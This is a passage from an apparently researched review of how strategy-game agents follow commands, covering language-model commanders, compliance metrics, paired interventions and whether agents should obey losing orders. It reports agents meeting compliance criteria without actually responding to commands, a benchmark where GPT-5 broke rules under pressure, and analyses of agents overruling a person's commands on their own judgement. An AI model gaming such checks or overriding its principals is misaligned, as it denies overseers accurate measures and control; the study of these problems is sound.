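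Even the size of the loss is uncertain, because the table omits DI-Star's own win rate. Ma and colleagues write that B, C and D did better than DI-Star after 1,000 steps, which puts DI-Star below 83%. According to the abstract on the conference website, *TacticCraft* preserves "up to 95%" of the original win rate against strong opponents. If DI-Star won 82% of its games, 95% of that would be 78%. Every configuration was above 78% after 1,000 steps. The best win rate fell to 36% after 5,000 steps and 18% after 7,000, which are 44% and 22% of that assumed rate. The claim therefore fits only the versions trained for 1,000 steps, which had the least time to learn a style.

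According to the same abstract, people without technical knowledge can steer the agent with commands such as "play aggressively", but Ma and colleagues report no test in which anyone typed a command. Although language models labelled the recorded games, the agent received the style vector rather than text.

The best sign that the vector affected play comes from a case study. Around step 5,000, Ma and colleagues gave configuration C a vector that combined lurkers with upgraded zerglings, which are fast fighters that take few resources to build. It won 73% of its games against the level 10 opponent, compared with 27% in the table for the same configuration at about the same stage. If both figures come from the same version of the agent, the choice of style raised the win rate by 46 percentage points. That would complicate the idea of a trade-off, because the agent won far more often than in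 the table when asked for a specialised combination. The table may average over many styles, some of them hopeless against this opponent. But Ma and colleagues picked this case because it was interesting, and they don't report the number of games or the styles behind the 27%.

In a second case, configuration B received a vector for the three-base economy and built unusually many defensive structures. That style's definition includes safety structures, so this could be compliance. But configuration B may also have learned to build that many under every style, and the paper describes no games with a different vector for comparison.

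Ma and colleagues state that later versions of the agent completely dominated earlier ones in direct matches. This is evidence that training did not simply make the agent worse, since a weaker agent should lose to its earlier self. However, strategies in StarCraft II can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a later version could defeat an earlier one and still lose to an opponent that the earlier one beats. Ma and colleagues also give no scores for these matches and do not say which styles the two sides were asked to play. If the claim is right, the later versions learned something useful against their predecessors, but it may not have been the style that anyone requested.

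## What changes when a language model relays the commands?

The agents discussed so far had to learn what commands mean from human games or rewards. A large language model can already roughly interpret a command like "build more air units", so some researchers place one between the commander and the units. The model reads the command and a text summary of the game, then picks a strategy. Scripts or a separate controller then move the units. This lets people steer a game in ordinary sentences, which *TacticCraft* promised but did not test.

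The design also removes the reward that taught other agents to ignore commands, because researchers mostly use these language models without training them to win the game. A script can't learn to ignore commands either, and it carries out any command it was written to handle.

Commands can still fail if the model misunderstands them, replies too late, or has no script that covers them. In a made-up example, suppose the model understands 90% of commands, the scripts cover 80% of those, and 90% of the replies arrive in time. The system then carries out only about 65% of commands, even if every script works perfectly.

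### From a text summary to a script

Several of these systems build on TextStarCraft II, an environment that Ma, Mi and colleagues (2023) presented in *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II*. A program summarises the game in text, listing resources, units, buildings, research and visible enemies. It sends several summaries at a time to a language model, which analyses the situation and writes a series of decisions, such as training a unit or constructing a building. Another program extracts these decisions from the reply and queues them. Scripts handle the details, including where a building goes and which enemy a unit attacks.

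In the main tests, nobody gave the model commands. GPT-4 Turbo won 12 of 20 games against the level 5 built-in opponent, and GPT-3.5 Turbo won 11.

The program that reads the language model's reply looks for known patterns and similar wording, so if the reply contains an action that isn't on the list of actions, the program may choose the closest one that is. A commander with an unusual plan could get an ordinary one without any warning.

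Other actions are on the list but not yet possible, such as training a unit before the building that produces it exists. Ahn, Kim and Choi (2025), in *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy*, found that earlier systems often produced such actions and repeated them. They counted how many of the model's replies the game could and could not execute. Their own system plans about three minutes ahead, so it needs fewer replies. It won 82% of its games as Protoss against a level 7 Zerg opponent. Their count of executable replies does not measure whether those replies matched what a commander wanted, and some may not have.

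### Wording and delay

In *Harnessing Language for Coordination*, Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2024) studied their own game, in which a player controls up to 2,000 units only by writing to a language model and placing markers on a map. The model writes a plan that gives each group of units a target position and one of five behaviour trees, which are fixed arrangements of conditions and actions, such as "attack an enemy in range, otherwise move towards the target".

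One study tested nine models on five tasks, with ten versions of the player's message for each task. The versions differed only slightly in wording, such as "Make a plan" or "Write down a plan", and "north" or "top", but could produce drastically different plans. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, won 19 of 50 games. It won 9 of 10 when the player marked the route on the map, but 2 of 10 when the player asked for squads across the middle of the map with the archers protected.

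Only one of Sonnet's 50 plans was invalid, so in at least 30 of its 31 failures the scripts ran a valid plan that didn't win. Some of those plans may have followed the player's message, because Anne and colleagues scored the outcome of each game, not whether the units did what the player asked. The failure rate is also out of date, since the next version of Sonnet won 26 of the 50 games in a preliminary test.

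The model's description of its plan is not reliable evidence of whether the plan follows the player's command. In one game, the player asked for troops on every bridge. The model's reply gave the total as ten, with five on one river and four on the other, but its plan correctly divided the army among all nine.

Delay was a serious problem because a plan usually ran for only 10 to 20 seconds. Sonnet's median reply time was 12.6 seconds, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's was 3.9 seconds. Anne and colleagues therefore allowed one plan per game, with no corrections. A "retreat" command that takes 12 seconds would be useless in such a short battle, but the same delay matters much less for a decision to build air units in a 15-minute game of StarCraft II.

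They also replaced the player's plan with a general request to find a winning strategy. Sonnet's wins fell from 4 of 10 to none on a task that required hiding in forests, but stayed at 3 of 10 on the task of defending bridges. The player's plan may therefore have mattered more on the forest task, though ten games are too few to be sure.

### Human players with an assistant

*Adaptive Command* extends TextStarCraft II so that a person can talk to the language model during a game. The model recommends a strategy and, if the player approves, changes the settings of a behaviour tree that manages the base and army. The player can still use the mouse and keyboard.

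Twelve people took part: four novices, four intermediate players and four experts at grandmaster level. Each played three games with the system and three without it, against the level 6 built-in opponent, and the order of the two conditions varied between players. Each skill level played 12 games in each condition, so we can convert the published percentages into numbers of games.

| Players | Wins without the system | Wins with it | Compliance rating (1–5) | Helpfulness rating (1–5) |
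|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Intermediate | 7 of 12 (58%) | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Expert | 12 of 12 (100%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 2.8 | 3.1 |

The improvement among novices is probably real. If the system made no difference and the games were independent, all five wins would fall in the assisted games only about 2% of the time. But the games were not independent, and one talented novice could account for three of the five wins. The intermediate players' two extra wins could easily be due to chance.

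Even if novices really did improve, their commands may have contributed little. The behaviour tree automates much of the economy, which beginners find hard to manage, so novices might have won just as often by switching it on and giving no commands. The study did not test this. The experts beat this opponent every time anyway, so their results cannot show whether obeying their commands leads to more wins or fewer.

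The compliance ratings are hard to interpret. They came from the research team according to the methods section, but from the players according to the results section. The team may have rated its own system generously, and players may have given higher ratings after winning. The scale also runs from complete failure to understand a command to perfect understanding with matching changes in play, so it mixes understanding with execution. A rating of 3 could mean that the model misunderstood the player or that the behaviour tree couldn't do what the player wanted.

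Ratings were lowest for experts, at 2.8 for compliance and 3.1 for helpfulness. The researchers suggest this is because experts use more sophisticated strategies and commands. An expert may want an attack at a precise moment or an unusual sequence of buildings, which a behaviour tree with limited options may not cover. Experts are also more likely to notice when the system does something slightly different from what they asked.

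Because players approve each change, the system gives advice as well as taking commands. In a published example, a player asks how to counter heavily armoured units, and the model recommends two types of ground unit. The player's message is a question, so there is nothing to obey. Later the player says "I want to play a sky army style", which is a command but leaves the choice of units to the model. It suggests two types of flying unit.

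Approval can prevent misunderstandings, since the player hears the proposal before anything changes, but it also makes compliance harder to define. If a player asks for an air army and then agrees when the model recommends ground units instead, the system has followed the approved plan but not the original request. The study does not specify which of these the rating is based on.

### Correcting a plan before the battle

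*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) tested whether feedback from a commander improves a language model's plan. In its StarCraft II scenario, 16 friendly units must cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize a position on the other side. The model reads a description of the mission, the terrain and the units, then gives each friendly unit one command to follow until the battle ends. The command is either to attack a particular enemy or to move to a point and fight anything on the way.

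The researchers gave the same two pieces of feedback on every plan. They first told the model to send both aviation units against the enemy aviation unit. They then told it to send only the scout to one of the bridges, split the other ground units into two groups, and move those groups towards the two enemy artillery units.

For each version of the system, Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans and simulated each one ten times. The average reward rose after each round of feedback, and the results varied less. The best version scored 3.4% below a human expert, who controlled the units throughout the battle.

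The evidence on casualties is weaker. Even after feedback, the plans led to more friendly losses on average than the human expert or the reinforcement learning agents used for comparison. Goecks and Waytowich show the casualties in charts but don't state how much feedback changed them. They think losses may have been high because each unit received a single command at the start, while the human and the other agents could react during the battle.

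The reward also penalizes losses so lightly that a plan can score higher despite heavy casualties. A unit earns 10 points for crossing a bridge and loses 10 when it dies, so sending it across to die scores the same as leaving it safely behind. If it destroys one enemy before dying, the plan gains 10 points.

The model probably followed the feedback. The two messages together cover all 16 units, so a model that obeys them should produce much the same plan whatever plan it started with. This would explain why the results varied less. Goecks and Waytowich also show one plan that changed as they asked, but they don't report how many of the five did. This would be easy to check because each command in a plan names a unit and its target.

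The researchers never asked for another plan without giving advice, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of a second attempt. They also gave only advice they expected to help, so the higher reward suggests that obeying a sensible commander helps, but doesn't show how much the system would lose by obeying a poor one.

### Models that command other agents

In three systems from 2026, a model gives the commands and no person is involved. *JEV-Star* pairs GPT-6 with JEV, a faster model that chooses from a list of possible actions. *STRATA* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in the strategy game Red Alert among several agents. *RTSGAMEBENCH* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses Beyond All Reason, a game with very large armies, to test models that read both text and images.

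| System | Who commands whom | How fast they decide | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JEV-Star* | GPT-6 sets goals for JEV, which picks the actions | GPT-6 takes a median of 27.6 seconds per plan in full games, and JEV 0.42 seconds per action | Wins, enemy units destroyed, response time and cost |
| Tian and colleagues | A strategic agent commands a logistics agent and a tactical agent | The strategic agent decides less often, and the other two also replan when a new command arrives | Wins, length of games and use of lessons from past games |
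| Kim and colleagues | A model commands groups of units run by game code | Every minute of game time in full games, and every 3 seconds or every minute in smaller scenarios, with the game paused | Wins and six measures of play, such as resources gathered |

None of the three papers reports how often the executor carried out a command. The "behavioral fidelity" measure that Kim and colleagues use rates whether automatically generated games work as designed, not whether units obey.

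*JEV-Star* comes closest because it records a plan and what followed. In a win against the level 7 opponent, the strongest that doesn't cheat, GPT-6 told JEV to build a second base at around 19 workers. JEV gave the command 83 seconds later, when it had 22 workers. This would be a failure under a strict criterion but a success under a looser one.

The program helps enforce GPT-6's commands by limiting JEV's options. When GPT-6's command is to save for a base, the program can remove less important purchases from JEV's list until there is enough money. This enforces the command reliably, but it makes JEV's choices poor evidence of compliance. For example, JEV never built a sentry, a type of unit, in the four games it won with GPT-6, but sentries were never on its list in those games.

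The plan also stays in effect while GPT-6 prepares the next one. JEV can make up to one decision per second, so it may make 27 decisions under an old plan before a new one arrives. This does no harm if the plan is to build a second base, but it could if the plan is to attack and the enemy has just received reinforcements.

With GPT-6, the system won all four games against opponents that don't cheat. JEV alone failed to beat a much weaker opponent in its only full game and never built a second base. This suggests that the plans helped, but the researchers had also improved the lists of actions and how the program carried them out, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning.

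Tian and colleagues let the commander learn from previous games without changing the language model's parameters. After each game, a review agent looks for lessons, and those with enough support from several games become short notes for the strategic agent. The system won 3 of 10 games without notes and 10 of 10 with the 16 notes it had collected over 80 practice games. All the test games used one map and one starting setup.

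The extra wins do not show that the other agents became more obedient. In some practice games, continuous infantry production used up the system's money, so the review agent revised its notes to limit batch size. The original command may have been too vague, or the logistics agent may have carried it out badly. Better notes can fix the problem in either case, just as the commander in Jacob and colleagues' experiments could adapt to an executor that understood the words in its own way.

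Tian and colleagues' system records the commands, actions and results of every game, so researchers could count how many commands it carried out. One of the notes suggests a command to form a group of three riflemen and three rocket soldiers while keeping at least 500 in cash, and a program could check each of those numbers.

Kim and colleagues had people play through the same interface as the models, so the two kinds of commander can be compared. In one-on-one games against the hardest of three opponents, people won all 10 games, while the best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, won 9 of 30. The game code could therefore carry out winning commands, so the model's losses must come largely from the commands it gave.

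The delay between commands also affected the results. In Kim and colleagues' system, the model can attach follow-up commands that take effect when set conditions are met, so a group of units doesn't have to wait a minute for its next command. Without these follow-ups, the win rate against the middle opponent fell from 43% to 13%.

Groups also have some built-in discretion. When given an ordinary move command, they stop to fight any enemy they meet and then continue, whereas a forced move makes them keep going. An ordinary move therefore allows a group to stop and fight and never reach its destination, but a program that checks only the group's final position would count the command as disobeyed.

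## How can researchers tell whether a command was followed?

To check automatically whether an agent carried out a command, researchers have to write a criterion for success. If the criterion is badly chosen, an agent can obey the command and fail the criterion, or meet the criterion without responding to the command at all. Leenders and colleagues discovered the second problem in their own MicroRTS agent in October 2026. By the end of training, the agent had reached or nearly reached its target success rate for all 16 commands. They then tested five commands by changing one at a time, and two had no measurable effect.

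### Commands with written definitions

A commander can send this agent only fixed symbols, so the researchers had to write only 16 criteria. Writing one for each of the many commands that people typed in MiniRTS would be impractical, and even "retreat" doesn't specify how far the army should go or for how long. A symbol like HEAVY means only what its designers define it to mean, so a program can check whether the state of the game matches the definition. The drawback is that commanders have a very small vocabulary, which doesn't include "retreat", and the experiment doesn't test whether the agent could understand a sentence.

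The agent always has four commands in force, one from each of four slots.

| Slot | Commands |
|---|---|
| Economy | STABILIZE (restore a basic economy), GROW (add workers), HOLD (stop adding workers), DOUBLE_BARRACKS (have two barracks) |
| Army composition | LIGHT, HEAVY, RANGED, LIGHT_HEAVY, LIGHT_RANGED, HEAVY_RANGED |
| Military posture | OFFENSE, DEFENSE, SPLIT (attack and defend at once), FLANK (spread units to both sides) |
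| Worker policy | ECON_ONLY (no distant attacks by workers), HARASS (send a worker into the enemy's half of the map) |

This gives 4 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 192 combinations. When a new command arrives, the program opens a window and follows the game until the command succeeds, fails or times out. If the commander replaces a command before its window ends, that window doesn't count. Repeating the same command doesn't restart the deadline.

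Once the agent has produced at least three new military units, the HEAVY command succeeds if at least 75% of them are heavy and fails if more than 30% are of other types. The window times out if neither happens within the deadline, which is 700 to 800 ticks for commands of this kind, or if the agent has no barracks at tick 350 or later.

The first three units usually decide the result. If two are heavy and one is light, 33% are of the wrong type and the command has already failed. The program counts a new unit whenever the number of living units of that type rises, so it can miss a unit that appears just as another dies. It can also credit the agent for a unit whose production began before the command.

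OFFENSE depends on where the army is. At every tick when the agent has at least one military unit, the program labels each of these units by its position. A unit is offensive if it is close to a visible enemy target, and defensive if it is close to the agent's own bases, barracks or workers. It is idle if it is about equally far from both and at least five cells from either. If o is the offensive share of the army and d the defensive share, the army is in offensive mode when

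o + d ≥ 0.40, o ≥ 0.55 and o ≥ d.

The middle condition makes the other two unnecessary, because if 55% of the units are offensive, at most 45% can be defensive. In an army of six, at least four units have to be offensive. OFFENSE succeeds if the army is in offensive mode for at least half of the ticks counted, with a minimum of 50 ticks and a deadline of 600. It has no separate failure condition, so an army that stays at home times out.

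Neither definition takes account of what the agent would have done under a different command.

### A success rate as a training target

During training, the agent should collect as much game reward as possible while succeeding at each command at least 80% of the time. For a command c, the success rate is

ρ_c = successes / (successes + failures + timeouts),

and the constraint is ρ_c ≥ 0.8. Each command has its own constraint multiplier, λ_c, which starts at 0.3. After each batch of play that contains at least five finished windows for the command, the training program updates the multiplier:

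new λ_c = old λ_c + 0.01 × (0.8 − r_c).

Here r_c is a smoothed success rate, equal to 90% of its previous value plus 10% of the latest measurement. The program keeps λ_c between 0.05 and 1.

Each command's multiplier, λ, determines how much carrying out that command counts compared with playing well. For each action, the program estimates five advantages, one for the game reward and one for the rewards attached to each of the four current commands. An advantage is how much better the action turned out than expected. The program puts the five advantages on the same scale, multiplies each command's advantage by its λ, and adds all five together.

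The command rewards are more detailed than the success rates. For most commands, the agent receives 12 points for success and loses 6 for failure or 8 for a timeout. It also gets small rewards along the way, such as 0.03 points for each tick in offensive mode under OFFENSE. The agent learns from these rewards how to carry out a command, while the success rate only adjusts their weight.

OFFENSE finished training with a smoothed success rate of 0.79 and a multiplier of 0.24. Suppose the next measurement is also 0.79, so the smoothed rate stays the same. The new multiplier is

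0.24 + 0.01 × (0.80 − 0.79) = 0.2401.

At a rate of 0.79, it would take 100 updates to raise the multiplier by 0.01, so training puts almost no additional pressure on the agent to carry out OFFENSE. At a rate of 0.30, a single update would raise the multiplier by 0.005, 50 times as much as an update at 0.79.

Leenders and colleagues also added a safeguard for commands that the agent cannot learn. If a multiplier stays near its maximum for 100 updates without a clear improvement in the success rate, the program lowers it to 0.05 until the rate improves. No command had a multiplier lowered in this way at the end of training. The 16 success rates ranged from 0.75 to 1.00, and they considered the constraints satisfied because every rate was at most 0.05 below the target.

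### Changing one command at a time

To test whether the commands made a difference, Leenders and colleagues froze the executor and removed the program that normally chose its commands. Every game started with the commands STABILIZE, LIGHT, DEFENSE and ECON_ONLY. The researchers gave the agent a new set of commands between ticks 250 and 900, as soon as it had a base, a barracks, four workers and at least one military unit.

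The games were a paired intervention, in which two runs differ only in one command. In the reference games, the new set of commands was HOLD, LIGHT, DEFENSE and ECON_ONLY. In each of the other games, one command was different: GROW replaced HOLD, HEAVY or RANGED replaced LIGHT, OFFENSE replaced DEFENSE, or HARASS replaced ECON_ONLY.

Six sets of commands, three opponents and eight random seeds make 144 games. Ten ended or stalled before the new commands arrived, which left 134. Excluding those ten doesn't favour any set, because every game used the same commands until that point.

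Leenders and colleagues measured physical quantities instead of the criteria used in training, mostly over the first 300 ticks after the change.

| Command | Measurement | Reference | With the command | Difference (95% interval) | Success rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GROW | New workers | 0.91 | 2.23 | +1.32 (+1.00 to +1.68) | 0.82 |
| HEAVY | Heavy share of new military units | 0 | 1 | +1 (no variation) | 0.75 |
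| RANGED | Ranged share of new military units | 0 | 1 | +1 (no variation) | 0.80 |
| OFFENSE | Average position of the army, from its own base (0) to the enemy's (1) | 0.469 | 0.463 | −0.006 (−0.017 to +0.006) | 0.79 |
| HARASS | Share of workers in the enemy's half | 0.109 | 0.088 | −0.021 (−0.067 to +0.023) | 0.79 |

HEAVY and RANGED completely determined which military units the agent produced, and GROW added more than one worker per game. OFFENSE and HARASS had no measurable effect. HEAVY had the lowest success rate of all 16 commands in training, but its effect here, like RANGED's, was as large as possible.

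The army was almost halfway to the enemy's base under DEFENSE and in about the same place under OFFENSE. The interval allows for a forward shift of at most 0.6% of the distance between the bases. The agent might have responded more than 300 ticks after the command, but a second analysis covers each game until the command's window closed. In it, Leenders and colleagues scored from 0 to 1 how closely the play resembled each command in the slot, including commands that nobody had given. HEAVY and RANGED raised the scores for their own unit types by about 0.8. OFFENSE and HARASS changed no score in their slots by more than 0.04.

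The training criteria would not have shown this difference, even in the same games. The agent met the criterion for GROW in 15 of 23 windows and that for HARASS in 15 of 22, which would suggest that it obeyed the two commands about equally well.

In all 40 comparisons against coacAI, the two games were identical up to the new command. The other two opponents, droplet and obiBotKenobi, behave randomly from the first tick, so only 1 of 67 pairs was in the same state when the command came. Those comparisons are still fair on average because the researchers chose the commands in advance rather than to suit the position. They are noisier, but noise cannot explain a change from no heavy units to only heavy units.

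The test also compares one command with another rather than with no command, because this agent always has four commands. GROW replaced HOLD, so some of the 1.32 extra workers may be due to the agent obeying HOLD in the reference games. OFFENSE was compared with its opposite, which should have made an effect easy to find.

### The price of a bad command

The commands that the agent followed could decide games. Against coacAI, giving it HEAVY instead of LIGHT turned eight wins into eight losses. In a larger experiment, Leenders and colleagues kept the same commands for the whole game, and the agent lost all 60 games against coacAI with HEAVY and won all 60 with RANGED.

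Economy commands also affected the agent's behavior and results. With HOLD, the agent had at most four workers in 95% of games, while with GROW it typically reached six. Its average score against 12 opponents, with a draw counted as half a win, was 0.49 with HOLD and about 0.80 with the other economy commands. Obeying HOLD for the whole game lowered the agent's score, even though the command sounds much less dangerous than "retreat".

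In the paired games, the agent won all 23 games with OFFENSE, all 22 with HARASS, and all 23 reference games. It had not followed either command at all, but a researcher who looked only at wins and success rates might conclude that it could follow them without playing worse.

### Why the success rates were misleading

Leenders and colleagues give three reasons why a command can reach its target without having any effect.

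Success depends on when the commander gives the command. The rules allow OFFENSE only once the agent has an army, so training mostly measured it in situations where it was easy to satisfy. In constructed positions with six military units, the agent met the criterion in 8 of 8 windows, but its army advanced just as far under every other posture command. In the paired games against coacAI, which were at an earlier stage, it met the criterion in 0 of 8.

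Some criteria, such as those for DEFENSE and ECON_ONLY, also describe what the agent does by default. HARASS is similar, because it succeeds if a single worker stays in the enemy's half for 40 consecutive checks. In the reference games, about 11% of workers were in that half anyway. With six workers, one of them could have been there about two-thirds of the time.

Finally, a command that does nothing produces few measurements, because the program that chooses commands learns which ones lead to wins and is unlikely to pick one that wins no more often than the default. In the last tenth of training, OFFENSE appeared in only 3% of the program's plans against coacAI. This explanation probably matters less than the others, because at least 40% of training games used randomly generated sequences of commands, which would still have included OFFENSE.

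All three explanations involve the difference between two quantities. The success rate is the probability of meeting a criterion when the agent receives the command. The effect of the command is

P(criterion met | command) − P(criterion met | another command),

with both probabilities measured from the same states. If the agent meets the criterion for OFFENSE in 79% of windows under either OFFENSE or DEFENSE, the success rate is 0.79 and the effect is zero.

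Leenders and colleagues propose using paired interventions to calculate the rate in the multiplier update. If the measured effect of OFFENSE were zero and the target stayed at 0.8, the multiplier would rise by 0.008 per update, 80 times as fast as in the earlier example. It would rise from 0.24 to its maximum of 1 in 95 updates. Training lasted about 8,370 updates, which would leave plenty of time for the added pressure to work.

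They have not trained an agent this way, and they would probably have to change the target to do so. If the agent meets a criterion half the time under another command, the effect of the command can't exceed 0.5, so a target of 0.8 would be impossible to reach. The training program would also have to continue the game from the same state at least twice for each measurement, which takes more computing.

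### Testing whether an agent listens

Researchers who study agents that invent their own signals had already encountered a similar problem. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) had pairs of agents exchange messages before each chose an action in a simple game. Changing one agent's message barely affected the other's choice in 89% of games with two possible actions per agent, and in 99.9% of games with eight. The agents had seemed to be communicating because a message often revealed what its sender was about to do.

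Lowe and colleagues distinguish sending informative messages from responding to them, which they call "positive listening". To measure listening, they put different messages into the same situation and calculate how much the receiver's action depends on them. The standard formula for this dependence is

I = Σ p(m) p(a | m) log[p(a | m) / p(a)],

where the sum runs over all messages m and actions a, and p(a) is the probability of the action averaged over messages. Suppose a commander says "attack" and "retreat" equally often, and the agent attacks with probability 0.9 after "attack" and 0.1 after "retreat". Then I is 0.37, out of a maximum of 0.69. If the agent attacks with probability 0.9 after both, I is zero.

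This method doesn't need a success criterion, so researchers could use it with typed commands such as "retreat". But an agent that did the opposite of what it was told would also score 0.37. The measure shows that commands affect what an agent does, but not whether the agent understands them in their ordinary sense, so it would miss semantic drift in which "swordman" comes to mean spearmen. It also covers only the next action, while a retreat takes many. Lowe and colleagues suggest extending it by sampling some of the possible messages and following the agents' behaviour for longer.

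They also warn against removing the messages to see whether performance falls. Neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar input, so an agent may play worse without the messages even if they contained no useful information. A later survey, *Emergent Language* (2024), likewise considers a fall in reward insufficient evidence of listening and describes the causal measure as a direct test. Xu and colleagues' MiniRTS agent RED had the reverse problem, playing much worse with meaningless commands than with none. Comparing "retreat" with a blank command might therefore show a large difference that had little to do with retreating. It is safer to compare two readable commands and check whether the behaviour changes in the requested direction.

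### Did training with commands produce a stronger player?

Leenders and colleagues also trained an agent without commands, using the same basic network, amount of play and sequence of opponents. They then compared the two agents over 100 games per opponent. The table shows results against the four strongest opponents, excluding draws.

| Opponent | Seen in training? | No commands | Commands chosen by a program | One fixed set of commands |
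|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISocketAI, 2023 competition winner | No | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TMA, 2024 competition winner | Yes | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The trained agent from *Gym-μRTS* | Yes | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| obiBotKenobi, 2023 runner-up | No | 0.55 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The agent with commands did much better against three of these opponents, including two that neither agent had faced in training. The differences against TMA and the eight weaker opponents were not statistically significant. When the two agents played each other, the one with commands won 97 of 100 games.

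For the last column, Leenders and colleagues picked one set of commands per opponent in trial games and kept it for the whole of each new game. The results did not differ significantly from the program's against any opponent, which contradicts the natural explanation that the program chose the right commands for each opponent.

Choosing a different set for each opponent hardly helped either. The best single set, which included GROW and LIGHT, scored an average of 0.921 against the 12 opponents. Picking the best set for each opponent raised this to 0.954, but only when the researchers used the same games to pick and score the sets. The advantage disappeared when they used separate games. Over 1,200 games, the program never changed DEFENSE and changed ECON_ONLY in only four.

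Leenders and colleagues therefore attribute the improvement to training with commands, combined with a good set of commands in play. This is possible, but the two agents also differed in design. Only the agent with commands has a module that controls how likely it is to produce light, heavy or ranged units. The module receives only the army command and no information about the game. For single-type commands, it has a built-in preference for the requested unit, which an additional training signal strengthens.

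The results for HEAVY and RANGED are weaker evidence of learned obedience because the designers had partly built in obedience to those commands. GROW is better evidence, since the module doesn't control worker production. The posture and worker commands had no comparable built-in help, and the two that were tested had no effect.

The module may also explain part of the improvement in win rates. Against obiBotKenobi, the agent without commands built mostly ranged units. When the agent with commands had to build ranged units against the same bot, it scored 0.11, compared with 0.97 for light units. The advantage may therefore come largely from sticking to light units. Leenders and colleagues did not test this by training an agent with the same module permanently set to LIGHT and no training on other commands. Such an agent would help separate the effect of building light units from the effect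 of training on varied commands.

The researchers also trained each agent only once. The statistical tests show that these two agents differ, but another training run might have produced a stronger agent without commands or a weaker one with them. Both agents trained on three maps, but they were tested on only one of these, always from the same side. The results therefore show that the agent with commands could beat unfamiliar opponents on a familiar map, but not how it would do elsewhere.

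### Comparing the measures

Researchers outside games also score success and compliance separately. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with MAC-Bench, which tests whether tool-using agents follow legal and security rules while completing tasks. Under pressure from simulated authority and urgency, GPT-5 completed 98.2% of the tasks but scored only 35.2% on compliance.

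Scoring compliance separately from winning is useful only if the compliance score measures how the agent responds to the command. The table compares measures that researchers have used or proposed, including Xu and colleagues' imitation loss, win rates and human ranking, and the rating scale in *Adaptive Command*.

| Measure | What it can detect | What can fool it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation loss | Whether the agent gives high probability to what people did under the same commands | Human actions that the agent can predict without the command, and better play that differs from the human's |
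| Change in win rate | Whether good and bad commands affect the result | Commands that disrupt play without being understood, and bad commands that the agent carries out skilfully |
| Task success | Whether the requested result occurred | Results that would have occurred anyway, and commands given when they are easy to satisfy |
| Human ranking | Which agent seems most obedient to the people using it | A preference for the first agent they meet, and too few participants |
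| Rating scale | How well the system seems to understand and carry out commands | Raters who want the system to do well, and a single score for both understanding and execution |
| Change in action probabilities | Whether the agent's next action depends on the command | Commands with reversed meanings, and responses that take many actions |
| Paired intervention | Whether changing the command changed the behaviour | Runs that start from different states, a measurement that misses the requested behaviour, and tests at only one stage of the game |

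## Should an agent obey a command that loses the game?

A paired intervention can show that an agent obeys "retreat", but not whether it should obey when an attack would win. Xu and colleagues think it should obey. Other researchers want the agent to work out the person's underlying goal, or to judge each command and accept only the useful ones.

### The case for strict obedience

Xu and colleagues treat commands as rules about how the agent may play, and want it to win as often as it can within those rules. The player decides whether to attack or retreat, and if the player orders a retreat, the agent uses its skill to retreat well.

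The RED paper acknowledges that researchers disagree about whether robots should be fully obedient, and defends strict obedience only in "restricted single-agent domains" such as video games. It argues that obedience there should do no more social harm than other ways of training an agent. This argument about harm doesn't show that players are better off with an agent that obeys a losing command. RED won almost no games under a deliberately bad commander.

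A stronger argument for obeying is that the player may care about something other than winning. Some people play to try out an idea, and they learn nothing about it if the agent overrules them. An agent that judged commands by its own chance of winning might have refused the student who wanted guard towers and then dragons.

The player may also know something the agent does not. A student who had switched off the fog of war might see enemy cavalry that the agent could not, and ask for spearmen. An agent that judged this command by its own view of the map could reject a winning plan. Xu and colleagues instead mention hidden information as a cause of the commander's mistakes. Hidden information is a reason to obey only when the commander sees more than the agent does.

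### Commands as evidence of what the player wants

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study an agent that treats each command as a clue. The person and the agent share a goal, but only the person knows exactly what it is. In each round the person commands an action, and the agent takes either that action or another one. The value of action a is

R(a) = θ · φ(a),

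where φ(a) is a list of the action's features and θ states how much the person cares about each feature. In a strategy game, the features might be ground gained and units lost. The agent can see φ but has to infer θ from the commands.

The person sometimes makes mistakes. They command action a with probability proportional to exp(R(a)/β), so they almost always ask for the best action when β is near 0 and command at random when β is very high.

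The best possible agent weighs every θ that could explain the commands so far and takes the action with the highest expected value. Milli and colleagues prove that, on average, this agent does at least as well in every round as one that always obeys. This follows almost directly from the set-up, because the agent can always choose to obey. They also prove that the best agent always obeys if and only if the person never makes a mistake. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the agent eventually gains by using its own judgement, but it also learns more slowly because the commands are poorer evidence of θ. In the long run, it obeys only when the command is the best action.

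As an example with invented numbers, suppose nine players in ten want to win and the tenth mainly wants to keep the army alive. Attacking is worth 9 points and retreating 6 to players who want to win, and these values are reversed for players who want to keep the army. With β at 2, as in most of Milli and colleagues' simulations, players who want to win say "retreat" 18% of the time, compared with 82% for those who want to keep the army.

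| "Retreat" commands so far | Chance that the player wants to keep the army | Expected value of attacking | Expected value of retreating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 8.7 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 33% | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 69% | 6.9 | 8.1 |

After one "retreat", the agent treats the command as a probable mistake and attacks. If the player repeats the command, the agent retreats. An agent that always obeyed would have retreated the first time, losing one point on average.

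The calculation assumes that the player's mistakes are independent. A player who says "retreat" because part of the map is hidden will probably repeat the command for the same reason, so the agent should give the second command much less weight than the table implies.

The agent's behaviour also depends on the β it assumes. With β at 1, it expects few mistakes and retreats at the first command, while with β at 10 it expects more and holds out until the eighth. Milli and colleagues prove that a simpler agent avoids this dependence on β. It picks the θ that makes the commands most probable and ignores how common each kind of player is. In the example, it would retreat at the first command whatever β it assumed. They consider this early obedience an advantage, because an agent that knows little about a person should give that person the benefit of the doubt.

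### When the agent's model of the player is wrong

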